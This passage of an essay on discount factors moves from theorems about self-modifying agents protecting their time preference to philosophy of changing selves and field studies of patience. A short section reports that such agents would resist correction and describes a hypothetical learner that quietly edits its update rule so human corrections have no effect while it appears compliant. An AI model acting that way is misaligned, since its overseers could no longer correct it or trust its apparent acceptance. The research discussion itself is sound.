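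This improves on Hibbard's result, which needs the rule that the agent changes only for a strict gain. Everitt and colleagues point out that under this rule even an ignorant agent would stay as it is, since it never sees a gain. Their own theorem lets the agent break ties however it likes. A realistic agent might let its γ slip from 0.9 to 0.85 if this would make no difference to any choice it could face. But if it might have to choose between 10 units now and 11.5 a step later, it would refuse the change, because with the lower γ it would take the 10. The agent protects the choices that are best under its current γ, and it protects γ itself only as far as those choices depend on it.

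The theorem assumes that neither the agent's utility nor its beliefs depend on the modifications, so it doesn't cover an agent that likes being patient or one whose partner rewards patience. The agent must also know which of its actions would modify it. Everitt and colleagues describe it as "nearly tautological" that realistic agents perform well according to their initial utility function, because that is what they maximise. The theorem shows what follows if someone builds a realistic agent, but it can't show that an agent will be realistic.

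### Resistance to correction

A realistic agent also protects a discount factor that its designers chose badly. Everitt and colleagues note that an agent with the wrong initial utility function will resist correction, and that an agent whose utility function changes as it learns will want to modify itself to stop learning. Suppose designers gave a realistic agent a provisional γ of 0.9 and meant it to learn the right value from people. Judged by its current discount factor, the agent's best choice would be to stop learning immediately and keep 0.9.

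Such resistance could be hard to detect. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, describe a learner that responds to both task rewards and human corrections, and edits its own update rule until the corrections have almost no effect. It would still perform its tasks well, so tests of its present behaviour would reveal little. Wang and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, illustrated with a small simulation, and don't claim to have found it in deployed systems. An agent could protect its discount factor, γ, in the same way, by appearing to accept every correction while leaving γ unchanged.

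### How strongly an agent defends its γ

The theorems show which way a realistic agent decides, but not how much the decision matters to it. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.4 will choose, five steps from now, between 1 unit immediately and 2 units a step later. It now values the 1 unit at 0.4⁵ = 0.0102 and the 2 units at 2 × 0.4⁶ = 0.0082, so it prefers the 1 unit. A successor with γ = 0.6 would take the 2 units, so the change would lose the agent about 0.002 by its current valuation.

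An agent with γ = 0.99 prefers the reward of 2, which it values at 1.88, to the reward of 1, which it values at 0.95. A successor with γ = 0.4 would take the 1, and the agent would lose 0.93, about 455 times as much as the impatient agent loses. The patient agent would give up almost a whole unit today to prevent the change, while the impatient agent would give up less than a hundredth of a unit.

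If the choice is k steps away, the loss is γᵏ × |2γ − 1|. The second factor is the difference in value between the two options when the choice arrives, and it is about five times as large for the patient agent. The rest of the difference between the agents' losses comes from the delay, γᵏ, and it grows as the choice gets further away.

| Steps until the choice | Loss for γ = 0.4 if its successor has 0.6 | Loss for γ = 0.99 if its successor has 0.4 |
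|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 0.002 | 0.93 |
| 20 | 0.000000002 | 0.80 |
| 100 | Less than 10⁻⁴⁰ | 0.36 |

A single distant choice may understate how strongly the impatient agent would defend its discount function. If the agent will face the same choice at every step, starting with the next, the losses add up to 0.13 for γ = 0.4 and 97 for γ = 0.99. When no step can bring more than 1 unit, everything after the present step is worth at most γ/(1−γ), which is 0.67 for the first agent and 99 for the second, so no change that begins at the next step can lose the agent more than this. For an agent with γ = 0 the limit is zero, and it would accept any successor in exchange for the smallest gain today.

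These figures bear on a dispute about whether short-sighted AI systems will stay short-sighted. Some people argue that an agent that wants results now will never make itself patient, because it would then stop getting results now. Others expect capable agents to end up with long-term aims whatever they start with. The first group is right that a short-sighted agent has no reason of its own to seek patience, and it has a full-strength reason to refuse a change that would affect the choice it is facing now. But its reasons to resist changes that take effect later are very weak, so it might accept one in return for a small reward or as a side effect of a useful upgrade.

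Weak resistance doesn't in itself make an agent more patient. The agent with γ = 0.4 would let its factor fall to 0.2 almost as readily as rise to 0.6. But an agent that has become patient by accident will work hard to stay patient, so if many small influences act on a population of realistic agents, more of them should get stuck at high values of γ than at low ones. This argument assumes that the influences stay small. It wouldn't apply to an agent that nobody bribes or upgrades, or to one whose γ can't be influenced.

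The same asymmetry gives designers a reason to start low if they are unsure which discount factor to choose. The agent would probably resist a later increase from γ = 0.4 very little, but it would strongly resist a decrease from 0.99.

### Must a rational agent keep its goals?

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, deny that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. They distinguish means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. Omohundro intends his argument to apply to agents with almost any ends, so it can appeal only to means-rationality. Southan and colleagues argue that an agent can abandon a goal without failing to take the means to any goal it has.

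In a simplified version of one of their examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she knows she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. She doesn't press it. She paints on the first day and stops on the second, when she no longer has the goal. It seems that she never neglects a goal while she has it. By the same reasoning, an agent could let its γ fall from 0.99 to 0.4 and then choose 1 unit now over 2 units one step later without making a mistake at any point.

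The example comes from a critic in the LessWrong discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*. The critic thinks Marian does make a mistake when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants the wall to be blue and keeping that goal is a necessary means to achieving it. Southan and colleagues call this the delay objection. They agree that it is normally irrational to ensure that you will later lack the means to your goal, but they make an exception when the missing means is the goal itself, because the failure then occurs only when you no longer have the goal. The critic answers that means-irrationality consists in not taking the means, and Marian fails to take them while she still has the goal.

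Another commenter objects that the argument fits only an extremely short-sighted agent, because an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible over its whole life can see that switching its goal to cakes will mean fewer paperclips. Southan replies that the agent's horizon is irrelevant, because he is arguing only that an agent wouldn't be irrational for abandoning its goal, not predicting what agents will do. He accepts that keeping a goal usually helps an agent to achieve it, and that an AI system might keep its goals for reasons other than means-rationality.

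The disagreement is about whether an agent's present goal applies to times when the agent will no longer have that goal. In a discounted sum it does, because the agent multiplies the value of each later outcome by the weight it now gives that date, regardless of the weight it will give it later. The agent therefore counts the loss of 0.93 when deciding whether to let γ fall.

Southan prefers to say that an agent can no longer fail at a goal it has given up. In one example, Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it. She drops the goal on Monday night and declines a piece on Tuesday. Southan counts no failures whether she keeps the goal or drops it. But if successes also count, she has one if she keeps the goal and none if she drops it. An agent can therefore have a reason to keep a goal it expects to achieve, even if it ignores what happens after it abandons a goal.

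The objection doesn't affect Hibbard's and Everitt's theorems, because both assume that the agent judges later outcomes by its present standards. It does weaken the claim that rationality alone makes every agent do so. Hedonistic agents were already evidence against that claim, because they maximise a definite quantity and yet give up their goals willingly. The objection does less damage to a more modest claim in *Instrumental Divergence*, by the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, which considers agents with randomly selected desires and finds that instrumental rationality biases their choices towards keeping those desires. Such a bias can exist even if no rule of rationality forbids giving them up.

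### Agents that make mistakes

Even a realistic agent protects its γ reliably only if it chooses perfectly. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) take Everitt and colleagues' model and give the agent one of four flaws: a slightly wrong utility function, slightly wrong beliefs, a discount factor that is too low, or a tendency to make slightly suboptimal choices. They ask how much value the agent can lose from a later step t onward if it has been free to modify itself until then. Each step brings between 0 and 1 unit of value, so the most it can lose is 1/(1−γ).

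The first three flaws do no extra harm when the agent can modify itself. Suppose the right discount factor is 0.99 but the agent uses 0.9. It chooses perfectly by its own factor, so it never adopts a successor that does worse by that factor. It keeps making the same mistake, and the largest possible loss is the same as for an agent that can't change itself.

That loss can still be very large. Consider an agent that must choose between 1 unit per step for seven steps and then nothing, and nothing for seven steps and then 1 unit per step forever. It takes the first option, which it values at 5.2, over the second, which it values at 4.8. Under the correct discount factor, the options are worth 6.8 and 93.2, so the agent loses 86 units out of a possible 100, close to the maximum of 87 that the theorem allows for these two factors. Being able to modify itself doesn't add to the harm, but it also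 gives the agent no reason to correct the mistake.

The fourth flaw can get worse with time. Call the agent an ε-optimiser if its first choice, of an act and a successor together, is worth at most ε less than the best available. After t − 1 steps of possible self-modification, its expected loss from step t onwards can be as large as

ε/γ^(t−1), up to the ceiling of 1/(1−γ).

This follows from discounting, because a loss of δ at step t counts as only γ^(t−1)δ at the first step. The agent's first choice can't fall short by more than ε, so γ^(t−1)δ is at most ε, and δ is at most ε/γ^(t−1). Later losses can be larger because they are discounted more. The table shows the bound for ε = 0.01.

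| Step | Largest expected loss, γ = 0.9 | Largest expected loss, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 11 | 0.03 | 0.011 |
| 45 | 1.0 | 0.016 |
| 67 | 10 (ceiling) | 0.019 |
| 459 | 10 | 1.0 |
| 918 | 10 | 100 (ceiling) |

Tětek and colleagues construct an agent that comes close to this bound. With γ = 0.9, it earns 1 unit at each of the first 66 steps, naming a slightly different successor each time. From step 67 on, its successors earn nothing. Discounted to the first step, this loss is 10 × 0.9⁶⁶, or just under 0.01, so the first choice is within the agent's margin of error, ε = 0.01. But measured from step 67, the agent has lost everything it could still have earned. An agent that can't modify itself and always chooses within ε of the best would still lose at most 0.01 at step 67.

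A mistake of this kind could also change the discount factor, although Tětek and colleagues don't consider the case. Patience protects an agent against such careless changes, as it does against bribes. In the earlier choice between 1 unit and 2 a step later, an agent with γ = 0.4 and a margin of 0.01 could adopt a successor with γ = 0.6 if the choice were at least four steps away, because it would then lose less than the margin. With the same margin, an agent with γ = 0.99 could mistakenly adopt a successor with γ = 0.4 only if the choice were at least 457 steps away.

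However, patience makes errors in an agent's beliefs more harmful, because small errors accumulate over a long horizon. If the agent's probabilities may be wrong by 0.01 at each step, Tětek and colleagues' upper limit on the loss is 1.7 units for γ = 0.9 but 99.5 for γ = 0.99. They observe that designers can sometimes get a better guarantee for an agent with several flaws by adjusting its discount factor. Heavy discounting limits the harm from wrong beliefs, but the harm from poor choices of successor then comes sooner.

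The growing bound is a worst case, and most flawed agents would do better. To reach it, an agent has to concentrate all its permitted error in the choice of a single disastrous successor, whereas ordinary mistakes would be scattered and might partly cancel out. In the model, the agent can also make any change to itself at any step, and nobody can step in to correct it. The agent doesn't know its own margin of error, and Tětek and colleagues leave open whether an agent that could reason about its unreliability would be more reluctant to modify itself.

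Whether the loss matters also depends on the date from which someone measures it. Under the agent's initial weights, the collapse at step 67 was a loss of less than a hundredth of a unit, and someone who cared that little about step 67 would not object. Tětek and colleagues are concerned about designers who care about the long run and introduced the discount factor only to make planning manageable. For these designers, the agent's small error at the first step leads to a loss of 10 units later.

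## Whose time preference should count when it will change

In the theorems about self-modifying agents, an agent judges every change by its present weights. That is enough to work out what the agent will do, but it doesn't explain why its present weights should be the ones that count.

Suppose a person has a discount factor of 0.4 now and will have a factor of 0.9 one step from now. They must choose between 1 unit now and 2 units a step later. By the present factor, waiting is worth 0.8, so it loses 0.2. By the later factor, waiting is worth 1.8, so it gains 0.8. If the later self has a share w of the say and the present self has the rest, waiting is better when

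0.8w > 0.2(1 − w), which means w > 0.2.

If the later payment were below 1.11 units, taking the earlier payment of 1 unit would be better under both discount factors, and if it were above 2.5, waiting would be. Between those amounts, the choice depends on how much the later self counts, which someone has to decide.

### Only present aims

One answer is that w should be zero. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, discusses a "present-aim theory" of rationality, which in its simplest version holds that people have most reason to do whatever best fulfils the desires they have now. On this view, the person in the example should take the 1.

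The theory's main rival is the self-interest theory, which says people should do whatever is best for themselves over their whole lives, caring equally about every part. Parfit thinks this position is unstable. A self-interested person can answer a moralist who asks why they favour themselves by saying that the question is what it is rational for *them* to do. But someone who favours the present can likewise say that the question is what it is rational for them to do *now*. If people may ignore a neighbour's discount factor because it isn't their own, they may also ignore one they will only have later.

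Adams (1989) denies that the self-interest theorist needs a special argument for treating persons and times differently. Parfit himself gives pain an importance he wouldn't give to the smell of eucalyptus, without arguing for the difference. If Adams is right, the parallel between "I" and "now" doesn't force anyone to ignore their later selves, but how much weight those selves should get remains open.

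Parfit's preferred version of the present-aim theory also allows present aims to be criticized, since it holds that some desires are irrational and others may be rationally required. Parfit imagines a man who cares fully about the next twelve months and half as much about everything after that. He would choose three weeks of pain in 13 months over two weeks of pain in 11 months. Parfit calls this pattern irrational because it draws an arbitrary line.

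A smooth discount function is harder to fault. Parfit's *Rationality and Time* (1984) describes a man called Proximus, who cares less about a pain the later it will come, knows all the facts and doesn't regret his attitude. The best objection to his attitude is that a pain hurts just as much whenever it comes. A self-interest theorist can't use this objection, because a pain also hurts just as much whoever feels it, and the theory still tells people to put their own pain first.

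Parfit allows that a present-aim theorist could require people to care equally about all parts of their own lives, which would count against factors of 0.4 and 0.9 alike. As *Parfit's P* points out, he rejects some versions of the critical theory but leaves several open. On all of these, the later factor counts only if the person now cares, or ought to care, about what their later self will want, and not merely because they will have that factor later.

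### Wanting to be patient

Some impatient people wish they were patient. In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that persons differ from other creatures in caring which of their desires moves them to act. An unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants not to act on that desire. Someone with a discount factor of 0.4 who would rather have 0.9 is in a similar position. Frankfurt was explaining free will and personhood, so his argument does not by itself show that this second-order desire should determine which discount factor counts.

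*Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018) examines that step. One could take it by weighting each set of values by how much the person wants to have it. The person in the example would then wait even if they preferred their present impatience by three to one, because the factor of 0.9 would still get a weight of 0.25.

Pettigrew has two objections to relying on second-order desires. First, they can change too, often along with the desires they are about. A person who approves of being impatient now may approve of being patient once they are patient, and appealing to third-order desires to settle the matter could start an infinite regress. Second, he sees no reason why the second-order desire should take priority. Someone whose discount factor is 0.4 and who wishes it were 0.9 could end the conflict either by becoming more patient or by dropping the wish.

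Another weakness of desires about patience is that they can themselves favour the present. A hyperbolic agent wants to be patient from tomorrow onward, and can sincerely want this while taking the 1 today. The approach also offers no objection to Proximus, who is content as he is.

### A vote among selves

Pettigrew's own proposal treats a person as a group of selves, one for each time. The utility that should guide a decision is a weighted average of the utilities that all these selves give to an outcome:

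U = α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + … + αₙUₙ

where the weights α lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The person then picks the option with the highest expected utility. Pettigrew wants to avoid two extremes. If only present values counted, people could never have reason to outgrow them. If only later values counted, people would have to adopt whatever values were easiest to satisfy.

The person averages the values of their different selves but uses only their present probabilities for beliefs. Pettigrew argues that a self could complain if the person ignored its values, but not if the person relied on the best evidence available now, because all the selves want the truth. The person should therefore average the discount factors 0.4 and 0.9 only if these measure how much the person cares about the future. If they are estimates of the chance of surviving the next step, the person should use today's estimate.

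The most practical objection, in Burri's (2022) *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, is that Pettigrew puts almost no rational limits on the weights, so his formula gives little guidance. For example, Pettigrew's character Fernando can bind himself today to give a tenth of his pension to charity, knowing he will later want to keep the money. Whether the formula favours doing so depends on the weights.

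Pettigrew suggests that people can reasonably give more weight to selves whose memories and values are close to their present ones, and this favours the donation. Burri responds with the example of Fernanda, who would now rather spend the money on quirky portraits but will later want to give it away. By Pettigrew's reasoning, she should commit to the portraits, yet it seems reasonable for her to give more weight to her later, morally better values. Closeness would similarly favour a person's present discount factor, which is 0.4 for someone about to become patient and 0.9 for someone about to become impatient.

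Pettigrew largely accepts the premise. He suggests reflecting on closeness when setting the weights but doesn't claim that rationality requires it. Burri doubts that any work in decision theory can do much better.

Burri also mentions the worry of the philosophers L. A. Paul and Sarah Moss that people can't adequately predict how a transformative experience will change their values. Pettigrew's framework allows for some uncertainty, because each possible state of the world includes the values the person would have in it. Suppose the later factor is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.5. By the later self's standards, waiting then gains either 0.8 or nothing, an average of 0.4, so the share needed to favour waiting rises from 0.2 to a third. But the person can calculate this only if they can say how likely each factor is.

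Another objection, which Pettigrew credits to Hild, is that the best option can depend on how much detail the person uses to describe the outcomes. Pettigrew concedes this and replies that the description should include everything any of the selves will ever care about. For selves with different discount factors, it would have to include the date of every payment. The problem doesn't arise when people know how their values will develop and expect no new evidence, so it doesn't affect the choice between 1 and 2 units.

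### What could fix the weights

Deciding how much a later self matters is partly deciding how much to care about later times. So a person whose time preference will change can't decide how much their later self matters without already taking a side, although they could with most other values.

Suppose the later payment is 1.8 units, so the person waits only if the later self's share of the vote is above 0.31. If they discount the later self's vote by their present discount factor, that self has 0.4 votes to the present self's 1. Its share is then 0.29, and the person takes the earlier payment of 1 unit. If they use the later factor, the share is 0.47 and they wait. They could average the two shares, but they would need to choose a weight for that average, and if they chose it by averaging too, they would need another weight.

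This regress can end. If the person first gives the two proposals equal weight, the resulting share is 0.38. Using that share to weight the proposals again yields 0.36, and further rounds settle at 0.35, whatever the starting point. The person therefore waits. However, the method assumes that each self would make the same proposal in every round. It also derives both proposals from discount factors, so it ends the regress without showing that discount factors should determine the shares.

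Weighting all selves equally avoids using either factor, but it amounts to a discount rate of zero between selves. It also makes the answer depend on the number of selves. With one impatient self and nine patient ones, the patient selves get 90 percent of the weight. Pettigrew argues that such a person could feel alienated from their own decisions, which would follow the wishes of distant selves who share few of their memories or values.

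Weighting each self equally can also favor giving in. Suppose a person with three selves can either fight an unjust society or conform to it. Each self values fighting at 2. The first two selves value conforming at 1, but the third, having come to like the society, values it at 5. Conforming therefore totals 7 and fighting totals 6. A person could similarly gain by adopting whatever discount factor gave their expected life the highest score, as the hedonistic agent did when it raised its γ from 0.9 to 0.99.

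Pettigrew prefers weights based on psychological connections between selves, an idea he takes from Parfit. Anyone could establish how many memories two selves share without using a discount rate, but that number doesn't determine how much weight the overlap deserves. And if shared values count as a connection, as Pettigrew proposes, the later self loses weight because its discount factor of 0.9 differs from the present self's. This gives the present self an advantage from the start.

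Sacrifice can be a reason to give a self's preferences weight, regardless of when that self exists. Pettigrew imagines Roshni, whose grandmother gave up her own interests to educate her. Roshni may reasonably let her late grandmother's wishes influence whether she goes to university. Similarly, someone living on money that a more patient earlier self saved could give that self's wishes some weight. This reasoning favors past selves over future ones, since a later self has not yet given up anything for the present one.

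*A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality* uses a form of temporal neutrality to support geometric discounting in general. Agents with constant discount factors of 0.4 and 0.9 both discount geometrically, so the result doesn't settle which one's time preference should count.

The threshold of 0.2 depends on the scale used to compare the two selves' scores. Pettigrew notes that rescaling a utility function doesn't change the values it represents, and he spends a chapter looking for a common scale. The example gives the present step a weight of 1 for both selves. If each self's weights instead add up to 1 over an endless future, the earlier self's loss from waiting becomes 0.12 and the later self's gain becomes 0.08. The later self then needs a share above 0.6. If the two selves have equal shares, the person would wait on the first scale and take the 1 on the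 second. Choosing a scale means deciding whether a patient self cares more about the future in total or spreads the same amount of concern over a longer time.

The threshold also depends on how much the later self cares about the past. By the time the 2 units arrive, the 1 unit would be in the past. Pettigrew's model of discounting gives past goods full weight, so the later self would count waiting as a gain of 1, and the threshold would fall to 0.17. But people often care less about what is over. In one of Parfit's examples, a hospital patient doesn't know whether he had ten hours of painful surgery yesterday or will have one hour later today, and he hopes it was the ten hours. Parfit thinks most people would share this preference. If the later self gave past goods no weight, waiting would be a gain of 2 and the threshold would fall to 0.09.

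### Money pumps

Settling on fixed shares wouldn't by itself make a person consistent. With equal shares, factors of 0.4 and 0.9 combine to give weights of 0.65 for the next step and 0.485 for the one after. The first delay cuts a reward's value by 35 percent, and the second cuts the remaining value by only 25 percent, much as in hyperbolic discounting. Today the person would prefer 14 units in two steps, worth 6.8 now, to 10 units in one step, worth 6.5. If they apply the same mixture again at the next step, they will take the 10, because the 14 will still be one step away and worth only 9.1.

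A standard argument against changing time preferences is that they let others exploit the person who has them. Suppose someone is due 1 unit on Wednesday and 1 on Thursday. On Monday their daily discount factor is 0.4, so they swap the Thursday unit for an extra 0.45 units on Wednesday. By Tuesday their factor is 0.9, so they give up 0.85 Wednesday units for 0.96 on Thursday. They now have 0.6 units for Wednesday and 0.96 for Thursday, less on both days than they started with.

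The philosopher Arif Ahmed objects to discounting by psychological connection because it can lead to preference reversals. Some memories fade in minutes and others last for years, so a person loses many more connections between a minute and an hour from now than over the same length of time a year away. Someone who discounts by connection will therefore discount roughly hyperbolically. Pettigrew proves that anyone who violates time consistency is open to exploitation. He admits that his own theory has this consequence, because people who always give extra weight to their current self will change their weights as time passes.

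He denies that this makes them irrational. Choosing an option that is certain to turn out worse than another is irrational, but having preferences that could lead to such a choice is not the same as making it. The person may never meet the trader. No other preferences would serve them better in every situation, either. With a factor of 0.9 on Monday, they would have refused the first swap, but they would also have refused other Monday trades that were good when judged by a factor of 0.4.

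Pettigrew compares this with the argument that people whose beliefs violate the laws of probability will accept bets that together guarantee a loss. He thinks that argument can be repaired, because a single utility function measures how well all the bets turn out. By that measure, averaged over the bets a person might face, some set of beliefs that obeys the laws does better than one that violates them, however the world turns out. When preferences change, there is no single utility function to use as the measure.

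The loss remains despite this reply. Both selves want more on each day, so both would prefer the original two units. But the loss doesn't show which discount factor was mistaken, since the person would have avoided it with a factor of either 0.4 or 0.9 on both days.

The same loss can occur between two people. Suppose Ann has a discount factor of 0.4, Ben has a discount factor of 0.9, and they share an account. A trader who dealt with Ann on Monday and Ben on Tuesday could make the same two swaps and leave the account with the same 0.6 and 0.96. We wouldn't conclude from this that either of them discounts irrationally, so it is hard to see why we should conclude it when the disagreement is between one person's Monday and Tuesday selves.

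The comparison is limited because a person can often foresee their own change, while Ann might not know what Ben will do. Someone who expected the Tuesday swap would compare the original two units with the final 0.6 and 0.96 and refuse the first trade, avoiding the loss without changing either factor. Ann and Ben could also protect themselves by agreeing on one set of weights for the calendar dates before the trader arrives. Whether they based the weights on 0.4, 0.9 or a mixture, the trader couldn't exploit them.

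## Whether learning changes people's patience

The last section's examples were of people whose discount factor was assumed to rise from 0.4 to 0.9. It is hard to establish how much real people's patience changes, because researchers can observe only their choices. Someone may take a smaller payment now because they care less about next month, or because they doubt that the later payment will arrive, need the cash, get the sums wrong, or want to do what they think the experimenter hopes to see.

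### Patience that nobody tries to change

Meier and Sprenger (2015), in *Temporal Stability of Time Preferences*, ran the same test in two successive years at a Boston centre that gives people on low incomes free tax help. Visitors made 22 choices between $50 later and a smaller amount sooner, and one in ten received what they had picked in one of them. The averages hardly changed. In 2007 the answers fitted a quasi-hyperbolic function with β = 0.71 and a monthly discount factor of 0.95, and in 2008 both figures were within 0.01 of those values.

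Individuals' choices were less stable. Among the 203 people who gave usable answers in both years, 73 percent of choices stayed the same, and the correlation between the two years' choices was 0.46. The correlation was 0.36 for β and 0.25 for the discount factor. Income rose by at least 30 percent for over a quarter of these people and fell by at least that much for about a sixth, but changes in income, work or family size did little to predict whose answers changed.

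Some of the instability must be noise. If everyone's patience were fixed and half the variation in answers came from passing whims, two tests would correlate at 0.5. Meier and Sprenger simulated people with fixed preferences who sometimes err, and an error rate like those in other studies gave a correlation of 0.45. However, more than 99 percent of the simulated people contradicted themselves within a single sitting, for instance by refusing $47 now and then accepting $44. Only 14 percent of the real participants did so. Real people seem to settle on an answer for the day, then sometimes settle on a different one a year later.

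Halevy tested people over a shorter interval, in a way that separates changing preferences from inconsistent ones. Economics students in Vancouver stated how much they would want in a week instead of $100 today, and how much in five weeks instead of $100 in four weeks. Four weeks later, they answered the today-or-next-week question again. In a second experiment, the sessions were five weeks apart, and the students didn't know beforehand that they would choose again. The three answers show whether a student satisfies stationarity, time invariance and time consistency, as defined in the first section.

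| Pattern of answers | First experiment (117 students) | Second experiment (59 students) |
|---|---|---|
| All three properties | 41 | 22 |
| Time invariance only, like a fixed hyperbolic agent | 12 | 6 |
| Stationarity only, like a geometric agent whose γ changes | 25 | 12 |
| Time consistency only | 15 | 3 |
| None | 24 | 16 |

In the first experiment, 61 students were time inconsistent. Only 12 of them had preferences that stayed the same between the two dates, and 9 of those 12 were more impatient about the distant choice than the immediate one, the opposite of hyperbolic discounting. The other 49 changed their answer to the same question. Most of the inconsistency in this group therefore came from changing preferences, or at least changing answers, rather than from a fixed, non-exponential discount function. On average, the students became slightly less patient, first wanting $103.68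 in place of $100 and later wanting $104.92.

Only 45 percent of Halevy's 117 students gave the same answer after four weeks. In Boston, 43 percent of people switched from the sooner to the later payment at the same point in a given list when they answered again a year later. The lists were different, so the comparison is rough, but if patience drifted steadily, many more answers should have changed over a year than over a month. Passing circumstances or careless answers probably explain much of the change. Carelessness can't easily explain all of it, because the answers of 50 of Halevy's students still changed if a difference of $1 counts as no change.

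Being short of cash is one such circumstance. In Halevy's first experiment, 25 students took the $100 immediately in every choice on at least one of the two dates, and 21 of them answered differently on the other date. Those 21 make up a third of the students whose answers changed. A student with no money until Friday may turn down a good return this week and accept it next month, even if she cares about the future equally both times.

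Doubts about being paid probably matter less here. They could explain why some of the 15 students kept to their plans without being stationary, like the wary agent described earlier. But about half of those 15 were more patient about the immediate choice than the distant one, which mistrust of the experimenter wouldn't produce. Halevy suggests that these students expected to miss more classes, and therefore more payments, towards the end of term.

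Inflation can have a similar effect on answers about money. Meier and Sprenger cite a survey from the 1970s in which people's stated discount rates rose along with prices. Someone who asks for more dollars next year because each dollar will buy less has not become less patient.

### A programme in Turkish schools

The strongest evidence that teaching can make people choose more patiently comes from the Turkish school programme mentioned earlier. Alan and Ertac (2017), in *Fostering Patience in the Classroom*, tested it in 37 state schools in Istanbul. Teachers of nine- and ten-year-olds spent at least two hours a week for about eight weeks on stories and games about the future. In the first story, a girl called Zeynep, who is saving for a bike, travels by time machine to one future in which she has saved and another in which she hasn't. A random draw assigned 15 schools to start in spring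 2013 and 10 to start that autumn, while the children in the other 12 never took part.

In the first test, children chose between two gifts today and a larger number in a week. Taught children needed 0.82 fewer gifts than the others to agree to wait, a difference of 0.29 standard deviations. In later tests, each child divided five tokens between today and next week, with a bonus for waiting. At the lower of two bonuses, children in the untaught schools allocated an average of 2.02 tokens to today, and taught children allocated 0.46 fewer. The effect was about the same for children who had just finished the programme and those who had finished eight months earlier.

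By spring 2016 the children had moved to middle school, and Alan and Ertac traced 63 percent of them. When asked to divide tokens between today and two weeks later, untaught children put an average of 2.06 on today, and taught children put 0.26 fewer (0.16 standard deviations). Some effect therefore remained after 27 to 34 months, although it had largely disappeared among children with weaker school records.

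Several of the usual alternative explanations look unlikely. Random assignment should have made trust similar in both groups, and by the second test every child had seen the first promised gifts arrive. A separate task with a gamble showed no change in attitudes to risk.

Alan and Ertac tried to rule out the possibility that the children chose to wait in order to please adults. Teachers left the room during the tests, and about a year after the first group finished, the children made one choice anonymously. The effect was larger in this test. Taught children put 29 to 32 percent fewer tokens on today, compared with 23 percent fewer in the earlier test at the same bonus. But to keep the choice anonymous, the researchers picked one child's decision at random and applied it to the whole class. In a class of 35, each child's choice had only a 1 in 35 chance of counting, so choosing to wait was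 unlikely to affect what the child received. The anonymous test is therefore good evidence that the children weren't just trying to impress adults, but weaker evidence about how much they would give up in order to wait.

It also doesn't exclude a wish to impress oneself. Alan and Ertac mention that the lessons may have led children to see patience as a valued trait. Such a child would be like the person with the cake who valued being patient at 0.3, and could wait for next week's gifts without giving next week any more weight. Alternatively, the children may have learned to predict better how the later gifts would feel. Gabaix and Laibson would expect training in imagination to have this effect, since their perfectly patient agents look impatient because they foresee the future poorly. They cite monkeys that discounted rewards by about 10 percent per second in an abstract computer task, but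 hardly at all in a foraging-like task with the same delays. Alan and Ertac say they can't claim that underlying time preferences changed.

Whatever changed, it seems to have affected behaviour outside the gift tests. Among untaught children, 23 percent got a low grade for conduct, and taught children were about 10 percentage points less likely to get one. This result is less secure than the others, because the teachers who gave the grades had also volunteered for the programme and taught it. Alan and Ertac looked for signs of leniency by comparing more and less experienced teachers, and found none.

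In a later experiment, described in *Does a Forward-Looking Perspective Affect Self-Control and the Demand for Commitment?* (Alan, Ertac and Gumus, 2020), children planned in advance how much chocolate to eat and were later allowed to eat it. Children who had taken a forward-looking programme planned to eat less and then ate even less than they had planned, so more patient behaviour need not be more consistent.

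None of the children had asked to become more patient, and adults decided what they would practise. About 60 percent of the teachers whom the researchers contacted agreed to take part, and even they knew only that the project concerned saving and financial awareness. The lessons were meant to avoid preaching. In one, the class reads a story about twin sisters with different time preferences and discusses how one of them might choose not to wait and have no regrets.

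### Other countries and other ages

Trials elsewhere have had less success. *Is Patience Malleable via Educational Intervention?* (Kaiser, Menkhoff and Oberrauch, 2023) combined 11 randomised trials that measured patience with real payments. On average, teaching reduced impatience by 0.056 standard deviations, and the data are compatible with no effect. The estimated reduction was about 0.18 standard deviations for primary-school children and indistinguishable from zero for people in their twenties. Effects generally faded after about 20 months, so the lasting result in Turkey is unusual.

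One of the 11 trials was their own, with shop owners in rural Uganda aged 16 to 82. Half the villages received a one-day course on budgeting, saving and borrowing, and 1,217 people gave usable answers by phone or in person, most of them about 15 months later. The course had no effect on average. Among the 209 people aged 24 or under, however, those in villages with the course put 14.6 percentage points less of their budget on the sooner payment than the comparison group, which put 77 percent on it. They were also more likely to say they were saving.

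The effect on young Ugandans is about half a standard deviation, nearly twice the effect of eight weeks of lessons in Istanbul. That is surprisingly large for four to six hours of teaching, and the estimate comes from a small part of the sample. The raw choices are easier to trust than the discount factors that Kaiser and colleagues fitted to them. Those factors average more than 1 even in the comparison group, which would mean that people prefer later money, but most of these people chose the sooner payment.

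A course about money can also teach people to borrow against a larger later payment instead of taking a smaller one now, which makes them seem more patient. Kaiser and colleagues looked for signs of this in Uganda and found no improvement in financial arithmetic, no change in borrowing or income, and no increase in the all-or-nothing choices that such reasoning would produce. Over 97 percent of participants said they trusted the payments, and excluding the others did not change the results.

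A 4.5-hour course for German teenagers didn't change their patience but made their choices more consistent over time, apparently because they had started to consider the experiment's payments together with their other money. In Liberia, young men with criminal records took a course of cognitive behavioural therapy that covered planning and saving. A year later they described themselves as more patient, but their choices between real payments hadn't changed. By contrast, when the Turkish children were in middle school, the programme affected their choices about gifts but not their answers to questions about self-control. The Turkish result is more convincing than the Liberian one, because people who want to give the right answer can do so most easily in a questionnaire.

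The effect of ordinary schooling is harder to assess, because people who are already patient may stay in school longer. A lottery for places avoids this problem. The economist Francisco Perez-Arce used one at a public university in Mexico City and found that the winners later made more patient choices. But a university place also affects how much people expect to earn and how easily they can borrow, and either could make them more willing to wait for money. Among the Ugandan shop owners who took no course, those with higher education were hardly more patient than the others, though few of the owners had higher education.

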